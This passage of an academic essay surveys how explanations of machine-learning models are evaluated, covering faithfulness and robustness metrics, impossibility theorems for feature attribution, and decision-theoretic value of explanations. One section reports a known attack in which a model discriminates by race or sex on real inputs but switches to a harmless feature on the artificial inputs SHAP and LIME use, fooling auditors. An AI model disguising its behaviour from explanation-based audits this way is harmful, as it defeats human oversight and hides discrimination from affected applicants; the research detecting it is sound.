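where *h*(*x*, *e*) is the person's guess for an input *x* from some chosen set. Subtracting the score that people reach without the explanation gives the explanation's own contribution. (Researchers score labels for features inside language models in a similar way, by having another model predict from the label when the feature will be active.)

Both the person and the set of inputs are unspecified. An experienced loan officer may predict a model's decisions better than an applicant given the same explanation. The choice of inputs also affects the score. Suppose a loan model uses only the debt ratio, but an explanation says it uses only late payments. If high debt ratios and late payments nearly always occur together in the bank's records, a reader who believes the explanation will predict almost every decision in those records. She will be wrong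 only about applicants with one but not the other, so the false explanation will score well unless whoever chose the test cases included enough of these applicants.

Even with both slots filled, predicting the model may not be anyone's goal. The engineer whose branch recorded missing account histories as zero months could learn to predict every refusal from the recorded inputs without suspecting that some zeros stood for missing histories.

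Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, replaced the person with a fixed procedure. They turn an explanation into one curve per feature, which shows how much each value of the feature raises or lowers the prediction. To predict a new case, a program reads a value off each curve and adds them to a constant:

*g*(*x*) = α₀ + *c*₁(*x*₁) + … + *c*ₚ(*x*ₚ).

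The score is *R*², the share of the variation in the model's own predictions on unseen data that *g* reproduces. On 13 real datasets and four types of model, the average score was 0.798 for SHAP, 0.540 for LIME, and 0.702 for partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies. The score depends on what an explanation contains. When the researchers shuffled the values along each curve, every method's average fell below zero, which is worse than always guessing the model's average output.

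The design of the program now fills the slots that a named task would fill. If the program may rescale each curve before adding, LIME's score rises to 0.762 and partial dependence's to 0.805, close to SHAP's 0.823. A reader who knows that LIME understates effects, and corrects for it, would learn much more from it than one who takes its numbers literally. The ranking also depends on the inputs. SHAP beat partial dependence by 0.096 on the real data but lost to it by 0.005 on artificial datasets with statistically independent features. That loss is tiny, but it occurred in all five artificial designs, and a theorem in the paper predicts it. Selbæk and Hammer also concede that an explanation could score well but be useless to a practitioner because it scatters its information over forty features.

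### Faithfulness

For an explanation that yields predictions of its own, such as a surrogate, Subhash and colleagues write unfaithfulness as

Σ *L*( *f*(*x*), *E*(*x*) ),

the loss *L* between the model's prediction and the explanation's, summed over a set of inputs of interest. A low total is worth having, because people who act on a false account of a model can make bad decisions.

The full list of a network's weights reproduces every output and so has a total of zero, even though it was almost no use to the loan applicant in the previous section. The survey treats a model simple enough to need no explanation as its own explanation, so that *E* = *f*. By this formula, a tree with three leaves and a network with a billion weights are both perfectly faithful, regardless of who has to read them.

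A feature attribution makes no predictions, so researchers test it by changing inputs and watching the model's output. Several different formulas for this test are called faithfulness. Some penalise an explanation for leaving out features that matter, some for including features that don't, and some for both. How much each error matters depends on the task. A loan applicant may waste a year working on a feature that has no effect. A scientist looking for unknown protein interactions can use her own knowledge to discard false leads, but she will miss whatever the explanation leaves out. Removing a feature also requires replacing it with a value from a reference input, and Subhash and colleagues note that the appropriate reference depends on the task and the field. Some attribution methods guarantee properties such as completeness and linearity, but these don't determine which reference input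 to use.

A score for fit can also rise while the explanation gets worse. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a small decision tree to tell which of twelve copyists had written passages of a twelfth-century Bible, and used LIME to explain one decision. LIME approximates the model locally and reports how well the approximation fits. With the original features the fit was poor (*R*² = 0.13), but LIME ranked every feature that the tree's rules use for that copyist at the top. The researchers then overwrote three randomly chosen features, one of them essential to the tree's rule, with a meaningless value. The fit rose to 0.39, but LIME now misidentified which features counted for and against the decision.

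The choice of inputs matters especially when someone is trying to hide how a model makes decisions. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) studied models that make similar predictions (a Rashomon set) but work differently. They repeated a known attack in which a model bases its decisions on race or sex for every real person. SHAP and LIME also feed the model artificial inputs, and on these it switches to a harmless feature, so the explanations name that feature. The researchers had built the models, so they knew the correct explanation. They compared the scores of explanations that named the protected characteristic with the scores of explanations that named a decoy, using ten such models across one lending and two criminal-justice datasets.

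The researchers tested two existing metrics that alter inputs and record how far the output moves. PGI alters the features that an explanation ranks as important and counts larger movements as better. PGU alters the unimportant features and counts smaller movements as better. PGI failed to put the correct explanation first for three of the ten models, and PGU failed for seven. The researchers' own metric, AXE, uses only real cases. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest for a case, finds the real cases most similar in those features alone, and checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the original case. AXE put the correct explanation first for all ten models. For one lending model, AXE gave explanations naming the applicant's sex a score of 1.00 and the decoy 0.68, while PGI gave them 0.03 and the decoy 0.15.

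The attack works through artificial inputs, so a metric that uses only real inputs has an advantage by design. AXE would probably work poorly if the decoy were closely correlated with the protected characteristic, because either feature would then predict the model's decisions. Ignoring artificial inputs makes sense for an auditor who wants to know how a bank treated last year's applicants, but not for an engineer who wants to know what the model will do with unfamiliar ones.

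### Robustness

People tend to expect that an explanation of one case also applies to a nearly identical one. Two applicants with almost the same file would be puzzled to receive quite different reasons. Subhash and colleagues found many formulas for this property, and what one paper calls robustness another may call stability or even fidelity. For changes of at most *r* in the input, three of the formulas are:

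- Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation, max ‖*E*(*x′*) − *E*(*x*)‖.
- Local stability is the largest change relative to the change in the input, max ‖*E*(*x′*) − *E*(*x*)‖ / ‖*x′* − *x*‖.
- Average sensitivity is the mean change when *x′* is drawn at random.

These formulas can disagree about the same pair of explanations. Suppose method A's attribution to the debt ratio rises by 0.5 points for every percentage point the debt ratio rises. Method B's attribution stays constant until the debt ratio has risen by 0.01 percentage points, then jumps by 0.3 points and stays there. For changes of up to one percentage point either way, the largest change in attribution is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, and the average change is 0.25 for A and about 0.15 for B, so B is more robust by both formulas. But the largest ratio of change in attribution to change in input is 0.5 for A and 30 for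 B, so A is far more robust by the formula for local stability. Two applicants comparing nearly identical letters would care about B's jump.

Another test in the survey replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and measures how much the explanation changes. A large change is the goal here, because an explanation that hardly changes cannot depend much on what the model learned.

An explanation that gives every applicant the same three reasons is perfectly robust but wrong for most of them. When a model's output changes abruptly, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too. Requiring local stability suppresses the explanation's response even to small input changes that alter the prediction. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend maximising robustness only as far as a requirement of faithfulness allows. They describe a similar tension between faithfulness and complexity,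 since a short explanation often cannot capture everything the model does. However, robustness and faithfulness don't always conflict, and averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can improve both.

### Explanations damaged on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer tested whether six measures could be used to identify the better of two explanations. They took curves from four explanation methods and made damaged copies, either by adding random noise of half, one or two times each curve's size, or by shuffling the values along the curve. The damaged copy describes the model less accurately, whatever task the explanation is for. The table shows how often each measure gave the intact explanation the better score, averaged over the 13 real datasets. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

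| Measure | Noise of half the curve's size | Noise of twice the curve's size | Shuffled values | Average of all four kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's *R*² | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
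| Complexity (entropy) | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

Faithfulness correlation and infidelity both check an attribution against how the output changes when inputs change. But infidelity gave shuffled explanations a better score than the originals about two times in three. Selbæk and Hammer think this is because shuffling preserves the sizes of the effects, and infidelity mostly responds to sizes. Sparseness and complexity also gave the damaged version the better score about two times in three overall. Noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which concentrates the importance just as attributing everything to the late payments does.

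Max-sensitivity does well here, presumably because noise makes the curves jagged. Flat curves would be more stable than the intact ones and carry no information, but the test included none. The researchers also warn that damaging curves may suit some measures better than others. Sparseness and complexity were not designed to measure accuracy, so the result doesn't show that they fail to measure what they were designed to measure. But it is a reason not to report them beside faithfulness as though a better score on either meant a better explanation.

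### Improvement in a target model

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, argued that "interpretability is not an absolute concept" and defined it by its effect on a recipient, which they call the target model. The target model can be a person or another program. A procedure is δ-interpretable if the information it passes on turns the target model *M* into a model *M′* of the same kind, with

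error(*M′*) ≤ δ · error(*M*).

A lower δ is better, and a δ above 1 means the information may have done harm. Requiring *M′* to be of the same kind means that the recipient must be able to use the information. For example, if the target is a weighted sum of separate inputs, advice about combinations of inputs doesn't count.

In one of their cases, the target was an engineer at a semiconductor plant, who was shown a list of at most four rules that an algorithm had derived from production data. He noticed a problem with some gas flows and fixed it. The share of silicon wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the error fell from 20% to 19% and δ is 0.95. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the paper, also gives δ for an earlier study in which 47 students judged from symptoms whether patients had a disease. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.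 The students reached 97% with one form of rules and 82% with another, so δ is 0.06 and 0.36. These figures can be used to compare the two forms of rules with each other, but not with the engineer's rules. According to Dhurandhar and colleagues, even a small increase in yield is worth billions of dollars.

The reason given for requiring better performance resembles Kitcher and Salmon's objection to van Fraassen: without such a requirement, any statement would count as an explanation of everything else. But because the definition measures usefulness directly, it doesn't require an explanation to be about the model it supposedly explains. A consultant who told the engineer about the gas flows without looking at any model would earn the same 0.95.

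The definition by Dhurandhar and colleagues explicitly leaves open the target model, the set of cases, and the measure of error. Changing them can change the ranking. On home-loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO, the researchers used a complex model to improve two simple ones. By accuracy, a simple probabilistic classifier gained more (66.9% to 67.8%) than a decision tree (71.1% to 71.6%). By AUC, which reflects how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones, the tree gained more (76.8% to 77.6%, against 75.9% to 76.1%). The differences are small and come without error bars, so they illustrate the point rather than prove it. Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge that their definition seems to need a goal. They reply that even people who sort data into groups without a correct answer have numerical measures of quality. They also concede most of what critics of task-free measures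 want by saying that the only way to know you understand a concept is to test yourself on a relevant task.

### When a score needs no task

Filling a slot does not always mean naming a task, which weakens the dilemma somewhat. A car's fuel consumption depends on how one drives it, so testers fix a standard route and publish a figure that is useful to people with different destinations. A bank could similarly use last year's applicants as the inputs for every test of faithfulness. This specifies part of the context but not an end-task. It works as long as other reasonable choices of inputs would rank the explanations in the same order, which researchers can check. For Rawal and colleagues' disguised models, metrics that used real inputs gave a different order from metrics that used artificial ones.

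It also doesn't always matter that a score measures something other than usefulness. A shuffled curve is a worse guide for the applicant, the auditor and the engineer, so a faithfulness test can reject it before anyone has chosen which of them the explanation is for. Subhash and colleagues defend properties on similar grounds, as a way to find promising methods before paying for studies with people. But an explanation can pass the test without being useful, as the full list of weights does.

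Several scores together can sometimes rank explanations as well as reject them. If one explanation is shorter, more faithful and more stable than another of the same form, few purposes would favour the other. But the scores can disagree. For example, a list of two features might have an error of three percentage points, and a list of ten an error of one. Someone then has to decide whether reducing the error by two points justifies eight more features. The applicant reading a letter and the scientist with a month to spare would decide differently, and the formulas for length and faithfulness don't determine whose answer to use.

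## What theorems about feature attribution show

No existing score ranks explanations well for every purpose. Two mathematical results from 2022 bear on whether a single attribution method could still be good enough for all of them. The first shows that a simple description that fits a complicated model well around one case must fit it badly somewhere else. The second shows that, with some widely used methods, people who see only the attributions can do no better than guess at certain facts about the model.

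### Four ways to attribute an output

Four methods are enough to follow both results.

- The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to a feature, or how fast the output changes as the feature starts to move.
- Occlusion replaces one feature with a reference value, often zero, and records how far the output falls.
- SHAP starts from a reference input and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's effect can depend on when its turn comes, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.
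- Integrated Gradients moves all the features together along a straight line from the reference input to the case. It averages each feature's slope along the way and multiplies it by the distance the feature has moved.

Suppose a model multiplies two features, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, and both equal 1 in the input being explained and 0 in the reference input. The gradient is 1 for each feature. Occlusion also gives 1 for each, because setting either feature to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. SHAP gives each feature ½, because it averages over the two orders in which the features can be added, and the one added last gets all the credit. Integrated Gradients also gives ½, because each feature's gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 on the straight path from the reference to the input, so its average is ½. All four calculations are correct, but the gradient and occlusion assign each feature twice as much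 importance as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do.

### Eight methods as approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods do the same kind of thing. Each finds the simple model *g*, from a class *G* of simple models, that best imitates the complicated model *f* around a case *x*₀:

*g*\* = the *g* in *G* that minimises E[ ℓ(*f*, *g*, *x*₀, ξ) ].

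Here ξ is a random change to the case, and the distribution of these changes is the method's *neighbourhood*. The loss ℓ measures the mismatch between *f* and *g* on the changed case. For all eight methods, *G* consists of weighted sums, and the weights of the best sum are the attributions. The methods differ only in neighbourhood and loss.

| Method | Changes to the case | What the simple model has to match |
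|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random changes drawn from a bell curve | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Random changes drawn from a bell curve | Outputs |
| Gradient × Input | All features shrunk very slightly towards zero | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | All features shrunk towards zero by any proportion | Slopes |
| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero, with more weight on cases close to the original | Outputs |
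| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features set to zero, with most weight on very small and very large sets | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Changes in output |

A model with a single feature, *f*(*x*) = *x*², shows the effect of the neighbourhood. At *x* = 1, the gradient is 2. Occlusion to zero gives 1, which is also the change per unit because the feature moves by one unit. Somebody could use either number to predict how the output changes when the feature does.

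| Change to the feature | True change in output | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of 0.1 | +0.21 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Fall of 0.5 | −0.75 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Removal (fall of 1) | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The gradient is nearly correct for the small rise but off by a factor of two for removal, while occlusion is exactly correct for removal but off by about a factor of two for the small rise. Halfway to zero, their errors are equal in size and opposite in direction. Which method is more accurate depends on the question, and this reversal further supports the middle claim.

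According to Han and colleagues, practitioners who get conflicting attributions for the same prediction tend to choose between them by rules of thumb such as personal preference. But if the methods approximate the model over different neighbourhoods, their disagreement need not mean that any of them has failed. Averaging the attributions doesn't help. The average of 2 and 1 is 1.5, which predicts a rise of 0.15 and a fall of 1.5 on removal, so on each question it is less accurate than the better method for that question.

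### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues turned this observation into what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let *d*(*f*, *G*) be the smallest worst-case loss that any simple model can achieve over the whole range of inputs:

*d*(*f*, *G*) = min over *g* in *G* of ( max over *x* of the loss between *f* and *g* at *x* ).

According to the theorem, if the loss of an explanation *g*\* stays below some small ε throughout one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*(*f*, *G*).

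In the proof, the new neighbourhood is the straight line from *x*₀ to the input where *g*\* has its largest loss. The largest loss on the line is therefore the largest loss *g*\* has anywhere. This is at least *d*(*f*, *G*), because *d*(*f*, *G*) is defined as the lowest worst-case loss available.

For *x*² between 0 and 1, with straight lines as the simple models and the absolute difference as the loss, *d* is 1/8, achieved by the line *x* − 1/8. The gradient at *x* = 1 describes the tangent there, which is off by 1 at *x* = 0. Occlusion describes a line that is off by 1/4 at *x* = 1/2.

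The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It shows only that if no simple model fits *f* everywhere, each one fits badly somewhere, possibly in a region nobody cares about. If *f* belongs to *G*, then *d* is zero and the theorem is empty. The theorem also doesn't prove that any two methods ever swap ranks, although the example of *x*² does. And a neighbourhood is only part of a task. An applicant who asks about modest reductions in her debt has told us roughly which inputs matter, but not how large an error she can tolerate.

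Still, the reversal appears with real data. Han and colleagues trained neural networks to predict life expectancy from World Health Organization records and loan repayment from home-equity applications. They explained 100 predictions and then, much as PGU does, changed the features that each method ranked lowest to see how little the output moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. The type of change used in such a test therefore largely determines which methods do best.

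Han and colleagues offer a way to choose among methods without naming a purpose. They argue that if the model is simple enough to belong to *G*, a good method should recover it exactly. For *f*(*x*) = 3*x* at *x* = 2, the gradient recovers the weight 3. Integrated Gradients gives 6, the weight times the input, so it fails the test unless one drops the multiplication. But 6 is the right answer for somebody who wants to know how much the feature adds compared with setting it to zero. Among the methods that pass, Han and colleagues choose the one whose neighbourhood suits the context.

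### When attributions are no better than guessing

The other, more influential result comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, a 2022 preprint that PNAS published in January 2024. It covers methods with two properties that their inventors usually consider strengths.

A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output over the reference inputs:

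φ₁(*x*) + … + φₚ(*x*) = *f*(*x*) − E[ *f*(*X*) ],

where *X* is a random reference input. The attribution in the loan example is complete, since its points add up to the gap between the applicant and the average applicant. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete. The gradient and occlusion are not, as the product *x*₁*x*₂ showed: their attributions added up to 2 when the output had changed by 1.

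*Linearity*, as Bilodeau and colleagues use the term, means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must receive the attribution that the method would give to its own function alone. (In the usual definition, which Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) state in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, the attribution for *f* + λ*g* must equal the attribution for *f* plus λ times the attribution for *g*.) Together, the two properties require the attribution for a model with one feature to be *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

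Consider *f*(*x*) = *x*² − *x* at *x* = 1, with two equally likely reference inputs, +0.8 and −0.8. The output at *x* = 1 is 0. The reference outputs are −0.16 and 1.44, which average 0.64. So every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. But the slope at *x* = 1 is +1, and raising the feature to 1.1 raises the output to 0.11.

Suppose *x* is an applicant's debt ratio, on a scale where the average is zero, and *f* is a risk score. The attribution correctly shows that her score is 0.64 lower than the average for the reference inputs. But she would be wrong to conclude that more debt would lower her score further.

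One misleading case could be bad luck. To show that the problem is general, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a statistical test. Someone wants to know whether a model has a certain behaviour near a case, for instance whether its output rises with a feature, and answers yes or no from the attributions alone. The *sensitivity* of her rule is the lowest probability, over all possible models with the behaviour, that she answers yes. Its *specificity* is the lowest probability, over all possible models without the behaviour, that she answers no. Their Theorem 3.3 states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its attributions,

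sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A person who ignores the attributions and answers yes with probability *p* has sensitivity *p* and specificity 1 − *p*, so guessing already reaches the limit.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the question is about a limited region around the case, and at least some of the reference inputs are outside it. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the region with any outputs further away. Functions made of a few straight pieces and neural networks can both do this.

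The proof follows almost directly from those assumptions. Let *g* be a second model, equal to 1 − *x* when *x* is positive and 1 − 0.1*x* when it is negative. At *x* = 1 its output is 0, the same as *f*'s. Its outputs for the reference inputs are 0.2 and 1.08, which also average 0.64. So *g* gets the same attribution, −0.64, although its slope at *x* = 1 is −1 and *f*'s is +1. Someone who sees only the output and the attribution cannot tell the two models apart. If she answers "it rises" with probability *p*, she is right about *f* with probability *p* and about *g* with probability 1 − *p*. The general construction works the same way for other behaviours. It keeps each model unchanged near the input being explained and adjusts it elsewhere until the averages match.

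### How far the theorem reaches

Sensitivity and specificity are worst-case quantities here. The theorem guarantees that every rule fails on some pair of models, but not that such pairs are common among the models people train. Proposition 3.10 of the same paper gives more information about how often an attribution has the wrong sign, but its proof assumes that the reference inputs average zero, a condition the proposition omits.

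The omission matters, for example, in models of the form *ax*² + *bx* at *x* = 1, with *a* and *b* drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. With reference inputs at +0.8 and −0.8, which average zero, the attribution is 0.36*a* + *b* and the slope is 2*a* + *b*. These have opposite signs about 24% of the time. A single reference input at 0.8 satisfies the condition the proposition states, but the attribution is then 0.36*a* + 0.2*b*, which has the opposite sign to the slope only about 1.4% of the time. Moving the reference input close to the case makes the attribution something like a local slope. People can therefore often avoid the problem by choosing reference inputs to suit their question, but they are then using the method for a particular purpose.

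The theorem also covers only complete and linear methods, not richer explanations. A plot of the output as the feature runs from 0.5 to 1.5 would distinguish *f* from *g*, even if no one had named an end-task. The theorem rules out recovering this kind of local fact from one number per feature when that number also depends on distant inputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem begins with a task, distinguishing two behaviours, and shows that a family of general-purpose numbers can be useless for it. For these methods, this is good support for the third premise of the argument in the first section, that no task-free property tracks usefulness across purposes. The theorem doesn't establish the stronger claim they make on a poster about the paper, that wanting to understand a black-box model is not well defined without a concrete downstream task. A proof that every task-free definition of a good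 explanation must fail would have to cover definitions nobody has written down yet, and neither 2022 paper attempts one.

### Experiments and direct querying

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments to test whether the worst case resembles practice. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested two end-tasks. Recourse means working out how changing a feature would affect the model's prediction for a person. Spurious feature detection means finding features that the model relies on when it shouldn't, such as a watermark in an image.

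SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did about as well as guessing. In some settings, simple local methods such as the gradient did better, as expected when the question is about small changes. In others, no method beat chance. These differences are hard to quantify because the results are given as curves of sensitivity against the false alarm rate, without summary figures. The results still show that the failure the theorem describes occurs in networks that nobody designed to defeat an attribution method.

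The researchers scored the answers against each network's actual behavior, which they found by changing the inputs and running the network again. Anyone with access to the model can do the same. For the two models above, running each at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to show that the output of *f* rises, from −0.09 to 0.11, while the output of *g* falls, from 0.1 to −0.1.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this *direct querying* once the end-task is defined, and prove a guarantee for it. It is an obvious method to compare attributions against. For simple questions it doesn't need an unusual amount of computation, because SHAP also has to run the model many times. Direct querying runs the model on the inputs that the question is about.

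The cost rises quickly when a question involves many features at once. Suppose a behaviour shows up in a fraction *q* of the inputs near a case. The chance that *n* random queries find it at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If the behaviour occurs only when each of four features falls within a particular tenth of its range, *q* is one in 10,000, and a 90% chance of finding the behaviour takes about 23,000 queries. With five features, it takes about 230,000. The guarantee that Bilodeau and colleagues prove has the same weakness, because the number of queries it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. In an illustrative setting, their formula gives a sensitivity of about 88% for 20,000 queries and 90% for about 22,000.

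Direct querying also requires access to the model, which a bank's engineer has but a refused applicant and the imagined regulator in *Unpacking the Black Box* do not. For people without access, the useful comparison is between an attribution and whatever else the bank could send, such as the results of a few queries chosen to address their question.

In the experiments, the researchers also knew exactly which change they were asking about. An engineer who suspects that a model has a problem but can't identify it doesn't know which queries to run. An attribution might suggest where to start, but the theorem doesn't address that use and the experiments didn't test it.

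### Simple models as the exception

The theorem applies only to complete and linear methods, so it does not cover the gradient. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the gradient does better. The paper examines how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. The recipient knows in advance that the model belongs to some class. After seeing the output for a case, she can discard every model that would have given a different output. After seeing the explanation, she can also discard every model that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining models form a less complex set than those left after the output alone.

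The measure of complexity here is Rademacher complexity, a standard quantity from learning theory. It measures how closely the best-fitting model in the set can match labels of +1 or −1 assigned to random inputs by coin toss. A set that can match almost any labels has high complexity, so the recipient who knows only that her model is in the set knows very little about the model.

For linear models, the gradient is as informative as possible, because together with the output it identifies a single model. For the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, it is not informative at all. We can take whichever function best fits the random labels and change it only in a tiny region around the case, so that its gradient there matches and its values at the labelled inputs stay the same. Restricting the set to functions with the given gradient therefore doesn't reduce how well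 it can fit random labels.

A small ripple in a function can make its gradient misleading in practice. Adding 0.01 · sin(1000(*x* − 1)) to *x*² changes the output by at most 0.01, but raises the slope at *x* = 1 from 2 to 12. Extrapolating from the gradient then suggests that increasing the feature by 0.1 will raise the output by 1.2, when the actual increase is about 0.2. The ripple hardly changes the attribution from occlusion to zero.

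Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals over differentiable functions and for SHAP over decision trees. They also prove that the explanations become informative again when the models are simpler or smoother, for example when the trees are shallow. An explanation can also be informative if the developer vouches that it holds throughout a region around the case. They conclude that without some assurance like this, current explanations of single decisions are meaningless, and they find it hard to imagine that such explanations would satisfy the EU's AI Act.

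That conclusion is too strong in practice, because a bank's model is not an arbitrary differentiable function and its developer usually knows a lot about how smooth it is. But the recipient of an explanation may not know this, and in this framework the same explanation can be informative to one person and worthless to another because they start with different knowledge. Context therefore matters even though the definition mentions no end-task. The definition also counts any reduction in complexity as informative, even if it is slight or irrelevant to what the recipient wants to know.

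Taimeskhanov and Garreau reach the same exception by proving when methods must agree. They consider methods that are complete for a single reference input, linear in the usual sense, and give zero to any feature that never affects the output. Under a further continuity condition, they prove that the attribution equals the slope times the distance from the reference input, plus a remainder bounded by how sharply the model curves. If the model is linear, the remainder is zero and all these methods agree. For *x*² at *x* = 1, with zero as the reference, the slope times the distance is 2 and the complete attribution is 1, so the remainder is −1. A lender whose model is close to a weighted sum has less need of attributions, and little reason to worry that methods will disagree or give the wrong sign.

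Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness too restrictive. They propose building attributions up from very simple models, each of which outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Once someone chooses how to attribute these simple models, linearity determines the rest. Different choices reproduce different existing methods, including one that matches partial dependence. The mathematics doesn't determine which choice is right, so someone still has to choose a method.

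### Correlated features

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose a bank trains its loan model twice. One version relies more on the debt ratio, and the other relies more on card balances, which carry almost the same information. A faithful ranking must put the debt ratio first for one version and card balances first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. The ranking can avoid this conflict only by leaving the two features tied, which makes it incomplete. The preprint proposes roughly that solution, averaging attributions over many trained models and leaving features within a correlated group unordered.

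This kind of instability is easy to find. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, compared attributions across networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. All the networks performed well, but their attributions had an average correlation of only 0.52. The networks may have worked in different ways, in which case their attributions should differ.

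Which of the three properties to give up depends on who will use the ranking. An auditor examining the one model that a bank uses needs a ranking faithful to that model, and has no reason to care how a retrained version would behave. A cardiologist looking for signs of disease wants to learn about patients rather than a particular network, so a ranking that changes with the random starting point of training is of little use to her.

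The same division between questions about a model and questions about the world explains a complaint in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, also from 2026, that many popular methods give importance to features with no statistical link to what the model predicts. Suppose a clinic's thermometer reads too high in warm rooms. A good model for detecting fever would subtract an adjustment for room temperature from the reading, so room temperature would get a sizeable negative weight, although it has nothing to do with who is ill. That attribution would mislead a doctor who took it as a clue about fever, but a technician deciding whether a broken room sensor matters would need it.

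## Measuring an explanation by the decision it improves

An auditor and a cardiologist can need different attributions from the same network, but the theorems don't measure how much either would gain. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when the facts are uncertain, offers a way to measure an explanation's worth by how much it can improve somebody's choices. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argued that people use explanation tools to make decisions, such as whether to sue a firm, deploy an algorithm or perform an experiment. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) gives the fullest formal treatment. A revised version by Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) appeared under the same main title at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

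They describe a decision task with five components:

- the actions *a* that a person can choose from
- the possible states *s* of the world, exactly one of which is true, though she doesn't know which
- a utility function *u*(*a*, *s*), which scores each action in each state
- a signal *V*, meaning everything she sees before she chooses, such as the inputs, the prediction and the explanation
- the probability *p*(*v*, *s*) of each combination of signal and state.

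The actions and states specify the end-task, and the average utility is the downstream metric. The signal covers one part of the context, what the person can see, but the list omits her skill and how much time she has.

Hullman and colleagues then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows all these probabilities, updates them correctly on seeing the signal, and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Her average score is

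*R*(*V*) = E[ maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v* ] ],

where the outer average is over signals and the inner one over states. Without a signal, she has to choose the same action every time, and the best she can do is

*R*(∅) = maxₐ E[ *u*(*a*, *s*) ].

A standard definition of the value of information is the difference *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅). It can't be negative, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore what she sees. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses an equivalent definition for advice from AI systems, and adds that real people may gain less because they misinterpret the advice or give it the wrong weight. Unlike the value of information, Harding and colleagues' measure of goodness can be negative, because it scores a single message in the actual situation and allows for a fallible listener.

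### Three faults and two explanations

Suppose a loan model has exactly one of three equally likely faults. Fault A makes the model read missing account histories as zero months, fault B makes it count some debts twice, and fault C makes it ignore recent payments. An engineer's only information is one of two explanations, both of which are always accurate. The A-explanation shows whether the fault is A, and the C-explanation shows whether it is C. She scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so her expected score is her chance of being right.

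| Task | No explanation | A-explanation | C-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it fault A? | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Is it fault C? | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Which fault is it? | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

With no explanation, her best answer to "is it A?" is no, which is right two times in three. With the A-explanation, she is always right. With the C-explanation, she is certain only when the fault is C, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise A and B remain equally likely and she is right half the time, so her overall accuracy is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, the same as with no explanation. If the question is "is it C?", the C-explanation makes her always right and the A-explanation doesn't improve her accuracy. If she has to name the fault, the two explanations are equally useful, because each lets her identify one fault with certainty and leaves her guessing between the other two.

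Both explanations carry about 0.92 bits of information by the usual measure, but that measure also depends on a task. It is the value of information when the engineer gives a probability for each fault and her score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one.

An explanation's value depends on the utility function as well as the question. Suppose the engineer has to decide whether to repair fault A, and that leaving it in place costs the bank 10 units, while a needless repair costs 2. She should then repair whenever the probability of A is above one in six. With no explanation that probability is one in three, so she always repairs, at an expected cost of 4/3. With the C-explanation, she can leave the model alone when the fault is C, because the probability of A is then zero, and her expected cost drops to 2/3. In the table, the same explanation was worthless for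 the question about A, because it could never make A more likely than not. In general, a signal has value only if it can change somebody's beliefs enough to change what she does.

### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell studied when one signal is better than another for every possible decision. His answer depends on an operation called garbling. Someone garbles a signal by merging some of its possible values, relabelling them or adding random noise, without knowing the true state. In symbols, *W* is a garbling of *V* if there are probabilities *q*(*w* | *v*) such that

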